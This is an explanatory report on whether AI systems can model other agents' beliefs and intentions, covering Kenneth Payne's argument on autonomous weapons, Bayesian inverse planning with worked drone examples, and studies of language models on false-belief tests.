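# Whether AI systems can model other agents' beliefs and intentions, and what this means for autonomous weapons

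## Beliefs, intentions and the question about weapons

People predict one another largely by working out what the other person believes and wants, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. How far machines have this ability, and how far they need it, matters for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval. If a small, unidentified drone flies towards a guarded building, the guards must answer three different questions about it, and so must any machine that replaces them.

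A gun needs little more than a movement forecast to hit a drone. A movement forecast predicts where something will be next, without making any claim about why. For example, a drone that is 400 metres away and closing at 20 metres a second will be 300 metres away in five seconds, provided that it holds its course and speed. Radar and arithmetic are enough to make this forecast, and a better model of how drones turn and climb improves it.

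Intention recognition means inferring the purpose behind observed behaviour. A drone approaching a guarded site may be on its way somewhere else, testing how quickly the guards react, or carrying a bomb. Even a perfect forecast of its next five seconds would not show which, because the drone could fly the same straight line for any of these purposes until late in the approach. Other evidence helps, such as a heavy load under the drone, or a similar drone that came the night before and turned back at the fence.

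The guards also need to judge whether the drone's operator, who may be a kilometre away, knows that they have seen him, because this can change how they should interpret everything else. Judging this requires belief tracking, which means keeping a record of what another agent takes to be true, including where it is wrong, and updating it. Suppose the guards broadcast a radio warning and the drone keeps coming. If the operator heard the warning, he is ignoring it, which is evidence of a test or an attack. If his receiver was on another channel, he doesn't know about the warning, and his steady course is weak evidence of anything. Guards who assume that he heard it may mistake a lost hobbyist for an attacker.

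Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and to use them to predict or explain what it does. Belief tracking is part of this ability. Forecasting a drone's movement over a few seconds doesn't require theory of mind. Over ten minutes, however, the drone's position depends more on what its operator wants than on its momentum, so a forecast that ignores the operator is less accurate. Intention recognition can be done with or without theory of mind. A guard may reason about the operator's aims, while a program may label a flight path "attack" because it resembles earlier paths that people labelled that way. The program can be right quite often without representing anything the operator wants or thinks.

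### A story about a torch

Psychologists use a standard test of whether someone can distinguish what another person believes from what is true. They might describe a guard called Anna, who puts her torch in a desk drawer and goes out on patrol. While she is away, a colleague moves the torch to a locker. The person being tested must say where Anna will look for it when she comes back.

The right answer is that Anna will look in the drawer, because she doesn't know that someone has moved the torch to the locker. This is a false-belief task, a test that asks what a person with a false belief will do. The belief is usually about where an object is. If nobody had moved the torch, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it is, and the experimenter wouldn't learn whether the child had considered Anna.

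This simple story is of military interest because deception works by giving an enemy a false belief and then exploiting how he acts on it. A commander who lights campfires on one hill and marches around the other has to keep track of both where his army is and where the enemy thinks it is. He also has to notice if the enemy's belief changes.

### Autonomous weapons and the levels of war

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Even a simple weapon can meet this definition, which concerns who makes the choice. The gun on the roof is autonomous if a guard switches it on at dusk and it fires at whatever meets its criteria, but not if he approves every shot, however good its aim. To use it autonomously, he has to decide in advance what will count as an attack, for drones and circumstances he has not yet seen. Limited versions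 are not new. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, noted that weapons-guidance systems already made decisions without human input, apart from the broad parameters that people set before any action.

Military writers also divide war into levels. The tactical level covers the individual fight, which here is whether the gun hits the drone. At the operational level, a commander coordinates many such fights across a theatre and decides, for instance, when to bring up reserves. The strategic level concerns what a state is fighting for, how much it will risk to get it, and what would make the other side stop. Here, that includes whether the government that sent the drone is looking for a pretext for war and would treat the shot as one.

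### Payne's argument

Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, has made the best-known argument that machines do well at one of these levels and badly at the other. He developed it over several years, and some parts are stronger than others.

Payne's argument starts with evolution. Early human groups could beat their rivals by assembling more fighters or by deceiving and surprising them. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Payne argues in his 2018 book *Strategy, Evolution, and War* that both methods required people to understand the aims of allies and enemies, and that theory of mind evolved to meet that need. Deception clearly requires this understanding. His argument about numbers, given in an Oxford talk titled *Strategy Evolves from apes to Artificial Intelligence*, is less direct and relies on a formula that Frederick Lanchester published in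 1916. When fighters meet in a series of duels, a group's strength grows in proportion to its size. When they can all concentrate on the same opponents, it grows with the square of its size, so a side with twice the numbers has four times the strength. Large groups therefore had a disproportionate advantage, but they contain strangers, and members have to judge who will fight and who will hang back. Payne acknowledges in the book that some of the evidence for this history is speculative.

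In the same talk, Payne described an experiment from a 2014 paper in which two players sit back to back and each chooses a shape. One wins if the shapes match, and the other wins if they differ. He reported that chimpanzees came very close to the mathematically best strategy and adjusted quickly when the experimenters changed the rewards. Humans did worse. His explanation is that the humans tried to guess what their opponent was thinking, while the chimpanzees responded only to the rewards. The scores alone do not prove this, but if he is right, trying to read an opponent's mind is a handicap in some contests.

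In his 2018 article, Payne expected machines to affect tactics first, by manoeuvring faster and using force more precisely than people can. He pointed to an AI system that had already outperformed an experienced military pilot in simulated air combat. He thought machines might also help leaders with strategy, as an "oracle" that tests accepted wisdom without the groupthink and over-optimism of a human staff. But strategic data are more ambiguous, he thought, and it is harder to specify what the machine should be trying to achieve. People often discover what they want, and how badly, only once fighting has begun. In that article, he worried more about a machine misreading its commander than about it misreading the enemy.

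Payne (2021) wrote in *Minds Make Strategy* that AI makes no attempt to understand the minds of other actors. It can therefore predict events in "toy universes", closed worlds with fixed rules, of which he considered poker a complex example. It is less able to gauge intentions in situations without such bounds, including strategy. In a Carnegie Council interview the same year, he explained why AI is better suited to tactics. He compared flying a fighter to playing Go, because the two sides trade moves and the problem is one of search and control. He called AI a "blisteringly fast and incredibly accurate trigger puller" but, "for now, at least", a poor strategist.

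Payne's example of strategy was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, urged President Kennedy to invade Cuba. Kennedy asked how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would respond, and LeMay said that he would do nothing. Payne thinks an invasion would have started a third world war, since the Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons on the island and would probably have used them. LeMay misjudged Khrushchev's will, an error that better aim or faster aircraft could not have corrected. Experienced human commanders can also lack the skill that Payne finds lacking in machines, and in the same interview he described human mind-reading as "pretty patchy".

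The argument is that machines will be strong in tactics and weak in strategy, because strategy depends on understanding other minds, which AI does not attempt, while tactics consists mostly of problems that computers can solve without such understanding. Each step in this argument can fail independently. Critics have questioned whether tactics and strategy separate so cleanly, and Payne himself said it was not clear where, between the operational and strategic levels, humans would have to come in.

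His second reason for the division was that machines have limited creativity. *Warbots* (Salisbury, 2021), a review of his book *I, Warbot*, describes his argument that machines search a given space of options far better than people do but cannot step outside it and redefine the problem, as strategy sometimes demands. A machine might pass every test of belief and intention and still lack this kind of creativity, or have it without understanding what its enemy was thinking.

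### Three rules for a warbot

*I, Warbot* also proposes three rules for a fighting machine, modelled on the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In the wording that Salisbury gives, the commander is the speaker. In substance they are:

- The warbot should kill only the people its commander wants it to kill, and as humanely as possible.
- It should understand the commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them.
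- It should protect the humans on its own side, sacrificing itself if necessary, but not at the expense of the mission.

The rule about intentions requires the warbot to have a theory of mind for its commander. None of the rules mentions what the enemy believes or wants, but the rule about killing can still require the warbot to judge the enemy's intentions. If a commander wants to kill only people who are about to attack, the warbot cannot carry out that order unless it can tell who is about to attack.

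Salisbury reads the rule about intentions as requiring the machine to check back with its commander, so that it does not keep pursuing something the commander no longer wants. That requirement also conflicts with the need for speed. In an earlier post, *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, Payne argued that the tactical value of such machines comes partly from deciding too quickly for senior officers to intervene. Against an enemy whose own machines react at once, he wrote, pausing for guidance is a poor strategy. A warbot that cannot stop to ask has to rely on its model of the commander's wishes, so the accuracy of that model matters more when there is less time.

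### What Payne changed

Payne has since revised the claim that AI does not try to read minds. In *Will machines make strategy?*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas that the magazine released as a recording in November 2024, he wrote that the claim had been true of most AI "until recently". When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Lee looked across the board at a man who was only there to move the pieces, so he had no opponent's mind to read. Payne thought language models were different because they had learned from text in which people constantly describe one another's motives. He cited a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed tests about other people's mistaken beliefs.

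Payne also asked a language model whose training data ended in the summer of 2021 how likely Russia was to invade Ukraine, as it did in February 2022. In nine of ten attempts, the model rated an invasion "likely", which means 60 to 79 per cent on the scale that British intelligence uses, and cited President Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights. This result is only suggestive. The model was consistent, but one invasion is not enough to judge whether its probabilities are generally accurate. Its portrait of Putin could also have come from other people's analysis, since he is one of the most written-about men in the world, although the model did dispute part of what the Russia specialist Fiona Hill had written about him. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Payne describes later simulated crises in which AI leaders judged and tried to deceive one another.

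### Three claims to test separately

Payne did not conclude that states should ban autonomous weapons. In the post on mission command he argued against trying, on the grounds that adversaries were unlikely to cooperate and that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to agree on definitions. Someone who wants to get from his argument to a limit on what a weapon may decide needs three claims:

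- Machines model other minds poorly.
- A machine can win a tactical fight without modelling the enemy's mind.
- Some lawful decisions to kill require a judgement about what a person believes or intends.

The three claims need different kinds of evidence. The claim that machines model minds poorly is about ability, so newer systems can overturn it. It also needs a standard of comparison, since LeMay would have failed a strict one. The claim about tactical fights is about what the task demands, and it can be tested by finding a machine that wins and examining what it computes about its opponent. The claim about lawful killing depends on what the rules of war require and how soldiers have to apply them, so no score on a psychological test or in a dogfight can decide it.

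It does not follow from the other two either. Suppose machines are bad at inferring beliefs and intentions but win their fights anyway. The rules on whom a soldier may attack could still depend entirely on things a sensor can detect, such as a uniform or a tank. A machine with no theory of mind could then fight lawfully as well as effectively. Now suppose machines become better than most soldiers at inferring intentions. Whether it is lawful to shoot a man walking towards a checkpoint might still depend on what he is about to do, which the machine would be better at working out.

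Showing that a machine will misjudge whom it may kill requires the claims about ability and law together. The claim about tactics adds nothing to that argument, but it explains why such a fault could go unnoticed. If a machine can win without understanding the enemy, its wins are not evidence that it understands. The gun on the roof may hit every drone that its operators send against it in trials, but this would not show whether it can distinguish an attacker from a hobbyist who never heard the warning.

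## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

To tell an attacker from a hobbyist who never heard the warning, a machine has to infer what the drone's operator wants and believes from what the drone does. The best-developed method is inverse planning. In ordinary planning, people choose actions based on their goals and beliefs, so someone who wants lunch and thinks the canteen is open walks to the canteen. Inverse planning is used to infer which goals and beliefs would make the observed actions sensible. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces the approach to work from 2005 onwards and treats it as equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the rewards an agent is pursuing from the agent's behaviour.

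### The calculation

A program that uses inverse planning takes four steps:

1. It lists the goals the agent might have and the beliefs it might hold, and gives each combination a prior probability, meaning how likely that combination was before the agent did anything.
2. It assumes that the agent acts roughly sensibly, so that actions which serve the goal, given the belief, are more likely than actions which don't.
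3. It computes how probable each combination would make the observed actions. This number is the likelihood.
4. It multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the results are the posterior probabilities.

In symbols, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

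"Roughly sensibly" also needs a formula, and most of this work uses the softmax rule:

P(action | goal, belief) = exp(β × Q(action)) / Σ exp(β × Q(each available action))

Q measures how well an action serves the agent's goal, given what the agent believes, minus a penalty for things like distance. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the best one. Suppose a drone on a bombing run can either continue or turn back, and Q is 2.2 units higher for continuing. With β = 1, it continues with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 probability of turning back allows for gusts, piloting errors and changes of mind, so one unexpected move doesn't rule out a goal.

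### A drone approaches

Suppose the guards know from their records that 70 per cent of the drones near their building are in transit, 20 per cent are probing to see how the guards react, and 10 per cent are carrying out a strike. A drone heads straight for the building. A drone in transit would do this with probability 0.1, a probe with probability 0.8 and a strike with probability 0.9. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.07, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.32. Dividing each by 0.32 gives posteriors of about 0.22 for transit, 0.50 for a probe and 0.28 for a strike.

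The drone then flies past the point where a probe would normally turn back. The likelihoods for this are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the posteriors from the previous step become the new priors.

| Goal | Before the approach | After it heads straight in | After it passes the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Probe | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Strike | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

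The drone's straight approach is strong evidence against transit, but it barely helps distinguish a probe from a strike. The guards can distinguish those only by whether the drone turns back. If probes turn back 100 metres out and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, the guards have five seconds left when they get that evidence. To distinguish them sooner, the guards would need a different kind of evidence, such as a camera image of a heavy load, rather than a faster computer.

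So far the example has left out beliefs. Suppose the guards are deciding whether a drone's operator is a hobbyist (prior 0.8) or an attacker (0.2), and they broadcast a warning that the operator has an even chance of hearing. The drone keeps coming. A hobbyist would keep coming with probability 0.1 after hearing the warning and 0.9 without hearing it. An attacker would keep coming with probability 0.9 either way. Across the four combinations of goal and belief, the probability of an attack is 0.31. Guards who assume the operator heard the warning would put it at 0.69. The full calculation also raises the probability that the operator didn't hear the warning, from 0.5 to 0.78.

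Over a longer encounter, the operator's beliefs change as he sees more, and the program has to track them. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models this case. At each step, the agent updates its belief from what it observes, then picks an action by the softmax rule. The observer multiplies the probabilities of all these steps together and sums over the states the world might have been in.

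### Comparisons with human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a wall blocked the direct route, and in others the wall had a gap. If the dot went around a wall that had a gap, viewers rated the goal directly beyond the gap as less likely, since a dot heading there would have gone through it.

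The researchers compared these ratings with three inverse planners, each with different assumptions about goals, and with a simple rule based only on the dot's latest move. A second group of 16 people watched the whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In another experiment, 23 people watched a dot reach its goal, once or several times, and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

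| Assumption about the dot | Goal at the pause | Goal earlier on the path | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best planner matched people closely in every experiment, but which planner was best varied. The simple rule also did well in the first two experiments. It fell behind mainly where the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier path was not. For instance, after a dot went round the wall rather than through the gap, viewers rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another, while the rule gave them about equal probability.

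These planners assumed that the dot could see the whole maze, so there were no false beliefs to infer. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) removed that assumption. In its scenes, a hungry student leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, one hidden behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, though the Mexican truck never appears, and that he had falsely believed it might be there.

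Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find round the corner. The planner's predictions correlated at 0.90 with their ratings of desire and at 0.76 with their ratings of belief. For a version that assumed the student already knew where every truck was, the correlations were 0.67 for desire and only 0.11 for belief. Baker and his co-authors explained the planner's weaker result on belief by arguing that movement reveals desires more directly than beliefs. Reaching for a glass, for example, shows what a person wants, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass.

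In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) reported similar figures over 73 scenes, 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The design and the make-up of the group exactly match those of the 2011 study, so this is probably a fuller analysis of the same ratings, not an independent confirmation. The later paper added a stronger competing model, a formula that turned features of the student's movement directly into ratings without representing his mind. This formula reached only 0.62 for desires but 0.77 for beliefs, nearly matching the planner, although its belief predictions fell into two clusters and missed most of the finer variation.

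That near-tie matters for certifying machines, because a program could do well on these scenes without tracking beliefs. A second experiment in the 2017 paper separated the planner from the formula more clearly. In it, 176 people watched someone search for food carts hidden from the viewers, and inferred the carts' locations from his route. The planner's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, and the movement formula's at 0.61.

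All of these figures measure agreement with people, not how often the planner or the people would be right about a real stranger. The experiments are good evidence that inverse planning captures how people interpret simple movement, but much weaker evidence that those interpretations would be correct in a war.

### Learning the pattern from examples

A programmer can train a neural network on examples of behaviour instead of writing down how a sensible agent plans. Rabinowitz and colleagues took this approach in ToMnet, published in 2018. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) says that the network learned representations of agents from their past paths and used them to make predictions. This approach is attractive because nobody has to specify the agent's possible goals, its costs or its value of β.

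A network of this kind can learn by comparing the behaviour it predicted with the behaviour that followed. It doesn't need labels for what the agent was thinking, which are rare. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that true information about mental states is unavailable in realistic settings. But learning without labels also makes the trained network harder to interpret. An inverse planner contains an entry for "the operator didn't hear the warning" that an engineer can look up. A trained network may contain something equivalent, or it may have found a regularity in the paths that works just as well on the training examples, and correct predictions alone won't show which is the case.

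The learned approach also needs examples of the right kind, a weakness it shares with neural classifiers of military intention. Militaries rarely have thousands of labelled examples of an enemy's attacks in advance. An inverse planner can infer goals in a building it has never encountered, because it computes what each goal would require there.

Some evidence suggests that representing other minds helps a learning agent to act, not only to predict. Xie and colleagues cite SymmToM, a 2022 study in which agents that modelled one another's mental states outperformed agents that did not. They still did worse than agents that were given the true mental states, so their models were incomplete.

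The two approaches can also work together. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a network could be trained to quickly approximate an inverse planner's slow calculations. The approximation would still depend on the planner's assumptions about goals, and it could add errors.

### Letting a language model supply the likelihoods

An inverse planner for a maze needs only a map and a penalty for each step. For a kitchen or a street, somebody would have to write out every relevant object, action and penalty, which soon becomes impractical. Several recent systems use a language model to supply this information, since it has been trained on a great deal of text about what people do when they want something.

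*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian structure but uses a language model to supply the probability of the next action for each pairing of goal and belief. The program tracks what a person believes about an object's location, for example by adding a container to the belief once the person sees the object inside it. It accumulates the probabilities over the whole sequence of actions and selects the pairing with the highest total.

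*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (August 2026) applies the idea to a robot working alongside a person. The two build a structure that each sees from a different side, and the robot doesn't know what the human's view should look like when they finish. For each candidate target view, a language model generates actions the human might take. In a second request, the model compares those predictions with what the human has done, and the robot uses the resulting scores as approximate likelihoods to update its estimate of the target.

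Cuzzolin's survey describes a related division of labour in the LaBToM system. A language model translates ordinary sentences about what a person thinks into a formal notation, and a separate inverse planner evaluates the translated statements against what it infers from the person's actions.

These hybrids extend inverse planning to scenes that nobody has modelled by hand, but they depend on the language model's likelihoods. If those likelihoods are wrong about how an attacker would fly, Bayes' rule will produce a wrong posterior that looks just as precise. The robot also works with an unusually helpful human, who wants the building finished, communicates with the robot and gains nothing by confusing it.

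### A formal definition

With planners, trained networks and hybrids all described as machine theory of mind, it is reasonable to ask what the phrase covers. Cuzzolin proposes a definition in two stages. A learning process f takes an agent and its surroundings and produces a model m of that agent:

f : agents × environments → models

The model then takes the surroundings and returns a set of "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, its emotional state or its likely next decision:

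m : environments → insights

In a second version, f produces a model for a class of agents, and the model takes the surroundings as input only when it is used. The guards would have one model for hobbyists and another for a hostile army's pilots, and could use either at a new site.

The definition covers every method described here, but it does not distinguish tracking an agent's beliefs from predicting its actions. A program that could only predict an agent's next decision would meet it. Cuzzolin adds stricter requirements, including continual learning, handling uncertainty, reasoning about what others think of one's own thinking, and seeking new evidence when the existing evidence is ambiguous. The guards' radio warning is an example of the last requirement.

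Cuzzolin also requires that a machine with no evidence about an agent start by using its own reasoning to simulate the agent. This is sensible for a colleague but risky for an enemy, whose training, aims and tolerance for losses may be quite different. Cuzzolin limits the method to agents that seem similar enough to the observer, but deciding whether an agent is similar already requires a judgement about its mind.

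### Missing goals and wrong priors

An inverse planner divides all of its probability among the goals on its list, so if the true goal is missing, the wrong goal that best fits the behaviour gets too much. Suppose that a fourth kind of drone operator wants to film the roof, and that his drone is as likely as a striking drone to head straight in and keep coming. If filming has a prior of 0.1, taken from transit's prior, then strike and filming each have a probability of 0.44 after the same two observations. Without filming on the list, the guards would have seen a probability of 0.78 for strike.

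A program can sometimes detect that its list of goals is poor, because every listed goal makes the observed behaviour improbable. In the 2009 study, Baker and colleagues calculated how well each planner explained all the paths in an experiment, and the planner that explained them best also best matched people's judgements. That check only compares alternatives that somebody has already supplied. It would not have revealed that a goal was missing in the case of the filming drone, because the drone's path fits a strike perfectly. Some researchers' programs generate goals during the encounter. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) cites work that treats open-ended goal inference as a Bayesian filter on proposed goals. This makes an omission less likely, though the filter can only choose among the goals that the rest of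 the program proposes.

The assumption that agents act roughly sensibly can also fail. Five of the food-truck scenes showed the student taking a route that was inefficient whatever he wanted or believed. In the 2011 analysis, those scenes produced most of the largest disagreements between the planner and the human raters. In 2017, Baker and his co-authors left them out of their main comparison and warned that people may assume too much rationality in areas where others don't plan well. A frightened or exhausted drone pilot might also plan badly.

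Priors cause a different problem, because they can be right for years and then suddenly wrong. Suppose the prior for a strike in the original drone example were lowered from 0.1 to 0.01 and the difference added to the prior for transit, as might be reasonable in peacetime. The same approach, past the same turning point, would then end with a strike probability of 0.25 instead of 0.78. Guards with peacetime priors would therefore be slow to recognise an attack on the first day of a war, while those who kept wartime priors after a ceasefire would be quick to mistake harmless behaviour for an attack.

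### An agent that wants to be misread

The softmax rule assumes that the agent acts to reach its goal and doesn't care what its actions reveal. An attacker who knows this can exploit it. Suppose he first sends his drone along a route that appears to pass the building. A drone in transit would take such a route with probability 0.9, a drone on a probe with probability 0.2 and a drone on a strike with probability 0.1, so the estimated probability of a strike falls from 0.10 to about 0.015. He then turns the drone toward the building and flies it past the point where a probe would turn back. With the same likelihoods as before, this final run raises the estimated probability of a strike to only 0.12.

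Allowing for a change of goal partway would help, because the program would give less weight to the harmless-looking first leg. If it ignored that leg entirely, the final run would raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.50. But ignoring earlier movements also discards genuine evidence that a drone is harmless.

A more direct answer is to model the attacker as having goals that concern the observer. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (*Help or Hinder*, 2009) took a step towards this by extending inverse planning to scenes with several agents, where one agent's goal may be to help or hinder another. To explain deception, the model must also represent an attacker who chooses his route partly for what it will lead the guards to believe.

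This makes the model recursive, since one agent now models another that models it, and researchers number the levels. Suppose a drone operator chooses each night whether to send a drone from the east or the west, and a guard chooses which side to watch. In the scheme that Xie and colleagues use for a game of hide-and-seek, a level-0 player only learns how often the other side makes each choice. A level-0 guard who has met several drones from the east will watch the east. A level-1 operator models the guard as a level-0 player, predicts that he will watch the east, and sends the drone from the west. A level-2 guard models the operator as a level-1 player and watches the west.

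Reasoning one level deeper doesn't always help. If the operator always comes from the east out of habit, the level-2 guard will watch the wrong side until he has enough evidence to revise his view. The guard therefore has to use the same few observations to infer both what his opponent wants and how deeply his opponent reasons.

The amount of calculation also grows quickly. Even without recursion, exact planning for an agent with incomplete information is intractable in general, and the 2011 study of food trucks had to restrict each truck's value to seven possible levels. That still gave 343 combinations of desires, before counting beliefs. Suppose the guards allow for only three goals and two beliefs, which makes six combinations. If the operator may attribute any of six combinations to the guards, there are 36 cases to plan for, and one more level makes 216. Programs can prune or approximate,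 but each shortcut discards some possibilities, and a deceiver will look for those.

The planner in the 2017 study modelled an agent that did not model its observer. This was enough for a student looking for lunch, who had no reason to care how others interpreted his route. The planner's close agreement with human judgement is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against a drone operator who cares how observers interpret his actions.

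## What language models show on tests of belief and intention

Developers train language models to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, whereas an inverse planner works from goals, beliefs and costs that somebody has listed for it. Anyone can then give a language model a story and ask what a character believes. GPT-4's success on such questions was part of why Payne revised his argument. How much that success proves depends on how else a model could have reached the right answers.

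### The early dispute

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave language models variations on the classic false-belief tasks and concluded that they could do about as well as nine-year-olds. The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of the classic tasks, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if she couldn't. He concluded that these models probably did not have theory of mind.

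Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the research that followed in *Understanding Large Language Models*. For the 2024 version of his study, Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. The same year, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a large set of established tests. GPT-4 matched people on tests of false belief and beat them on tests of irony and other non-literal language. But its training data probably included those tests, and when Chen and colleagues wrote a new set, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

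The failures could also have more than one cause. Pi and colleagues traced many of the errors that models made on Ullman's altered stories to gaps in general knowledge. A model may have learned that people believe what they see, yet fail to work out that they can see what is inside a transparent bag. When the researchers spelled this out in the story, many of the errors disappeared. Guards who use a model to work out what a drone's operator has seen would get the same wrong answer whether the model lacked general knowledge or couldn't reason about beliefs, although an engineer would repair the two faults differently.

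### Right answers without belief tracking

Suppose that in every story in a test, the object starts in the first place mentioned, and every question is about someone who didn't see it being moved. A program that always answers with the first place mentioned gets full marks without considering what anyone believes. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, presents a method for finding shortcuts in datasets used to test or train theory of mind. It reports that shortcuts alone gave up to 99 per cent accuracy on some tasks. Questions about belief were especially vulnerable, because many of them only require tracking a state, such as where the torch was when Anna last saw it. Questions about intention were less vulnerable, because they usually require more than tracking who was where.

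This finding makes a high score on the affected datasets much weaker evidence that a model tracks beliefs, but it doesn't show that any particular model took a shortcut. A model that tracked Anna's belief would get the same score. To distinguish the two, researchers need stories in which the shortcut gives a different answer from tracking the belief.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used a test with this property. It has 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions. The main character either sees someone move the object or doesn't. The versions also vary which location the story mentions first and last, so a program that always names the first location would be right only half the time. The question may say that the character "thinks" the object is in a certain place, or that she "goes to get" it from there. The researchers gave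 all 192 versions to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and counted the location each model rated more probable as its answer. In earlier research with the same stories, people answered 83 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly.

Larger models did better when the character held a false belief but worse when she had watched the move and so held a true one. The word "thinks" partly explains this, since models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones when the question contained it, while "goes to get" had the opposite effect. English speakers tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they doubt it or know it is wrong, and "Alex knows" when they are sure. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to attribute a false belief to the character whenever "thinks" appears, regardless of what she saw.

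People have the same bias. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that the word "thinks" affected people about as strongly as it affected models. Only 34 per cent of the models were sensitive to what the character had seen when the story merely implied it, and people were more sensitive than the models. Larger models came closer to people, but none fully accounted for how people answered. The statistics of language may therefore be enough to explain the bias in people, but not their sensitivity to what a character knows.

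A guard might get different answers from one of these models about a drone operator depending on whether the guard's report says the operator "thinks" nobody has seen him or "flies as if" nobody has.

### Altered stories and written reasoning

Ullman tested only a handful of alterations. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested such changes systematically in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven scenarios, altered each in up to ten ways, and generated 1,088 questions, including checks on whether the model knew where things really were. They gave these to six open models from 2023 and 2024, first asking for a direct answer and then asking the model to write down what the character believed after each sentence of the story. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on the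 belief tasks.

| What changed in the story | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 90 |
| The character can see into the container | 39 | 44 |
| The object is on something instead of in it | 33 | 24 |
| The character can't understand the label | 35 | 27 |
| The character filled or labelled the container herself | 46 | 50 |
| The question concerns another person's belief | 72 | 77 |
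| The object changes state by itself | 56 | 44 |
| The story includes irrelevant details | 67 | 79 |
| The character can go by past experience | 51 | 52 |
| A known trickster gives information | 36 | 61 |
| The character must judge from someone's tastes | 38 | 26 |

Writing out reasoning steps helped most with the trickster and the unaltered stories. It made results worse in four of the ten altered versions, including the one where the object changes by itself. Nickel and colleagues think that a long chain of steps can cause a model to lose track of a detail from early in the story, such as the fact that the character can't read. Still, models that wrote correct steps tended to give correct answers, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58.

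No model scored above 50 per cent on all ten alterations, which was the researchers' standard for a robust theory of mind. Llama 3 and DBRX met a weaker standard of 50 per cent on at least five. Both standards are low, since random guessing would get about half of the two-way questions right. The scores for individual models are also imprecise. They vary in steps of 7 points or more, so each model must have been tested on about 14 questions or fewer per alteration.

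These were not reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. That training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different responses and its trainers reward the ones that succeed. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four passed the ordinary false-belief tasks. On questions about what one character believed about another's belief, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake, by merging what the two characters knew.

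For the harder test, de Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new stories, two for each of seven kinds of alteration, because the models might have seen Ullman's originals in training. Each response could earn one point, or half a point if the reasoning came close or the model later corrected its answer. Claude scored 10 out of 14, GPT-5 scored 9.5, and the other two models scored 9 each. With its reasoning switched off, Claude scored 7.

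Two kinds of alteration accounted for about four-fifths of the points the reasoning models lost. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude recognised "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But if the flower is on top of the suitcase, Adu can see it as soon as he walks in. No model earned any points on this kind of story. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the room.

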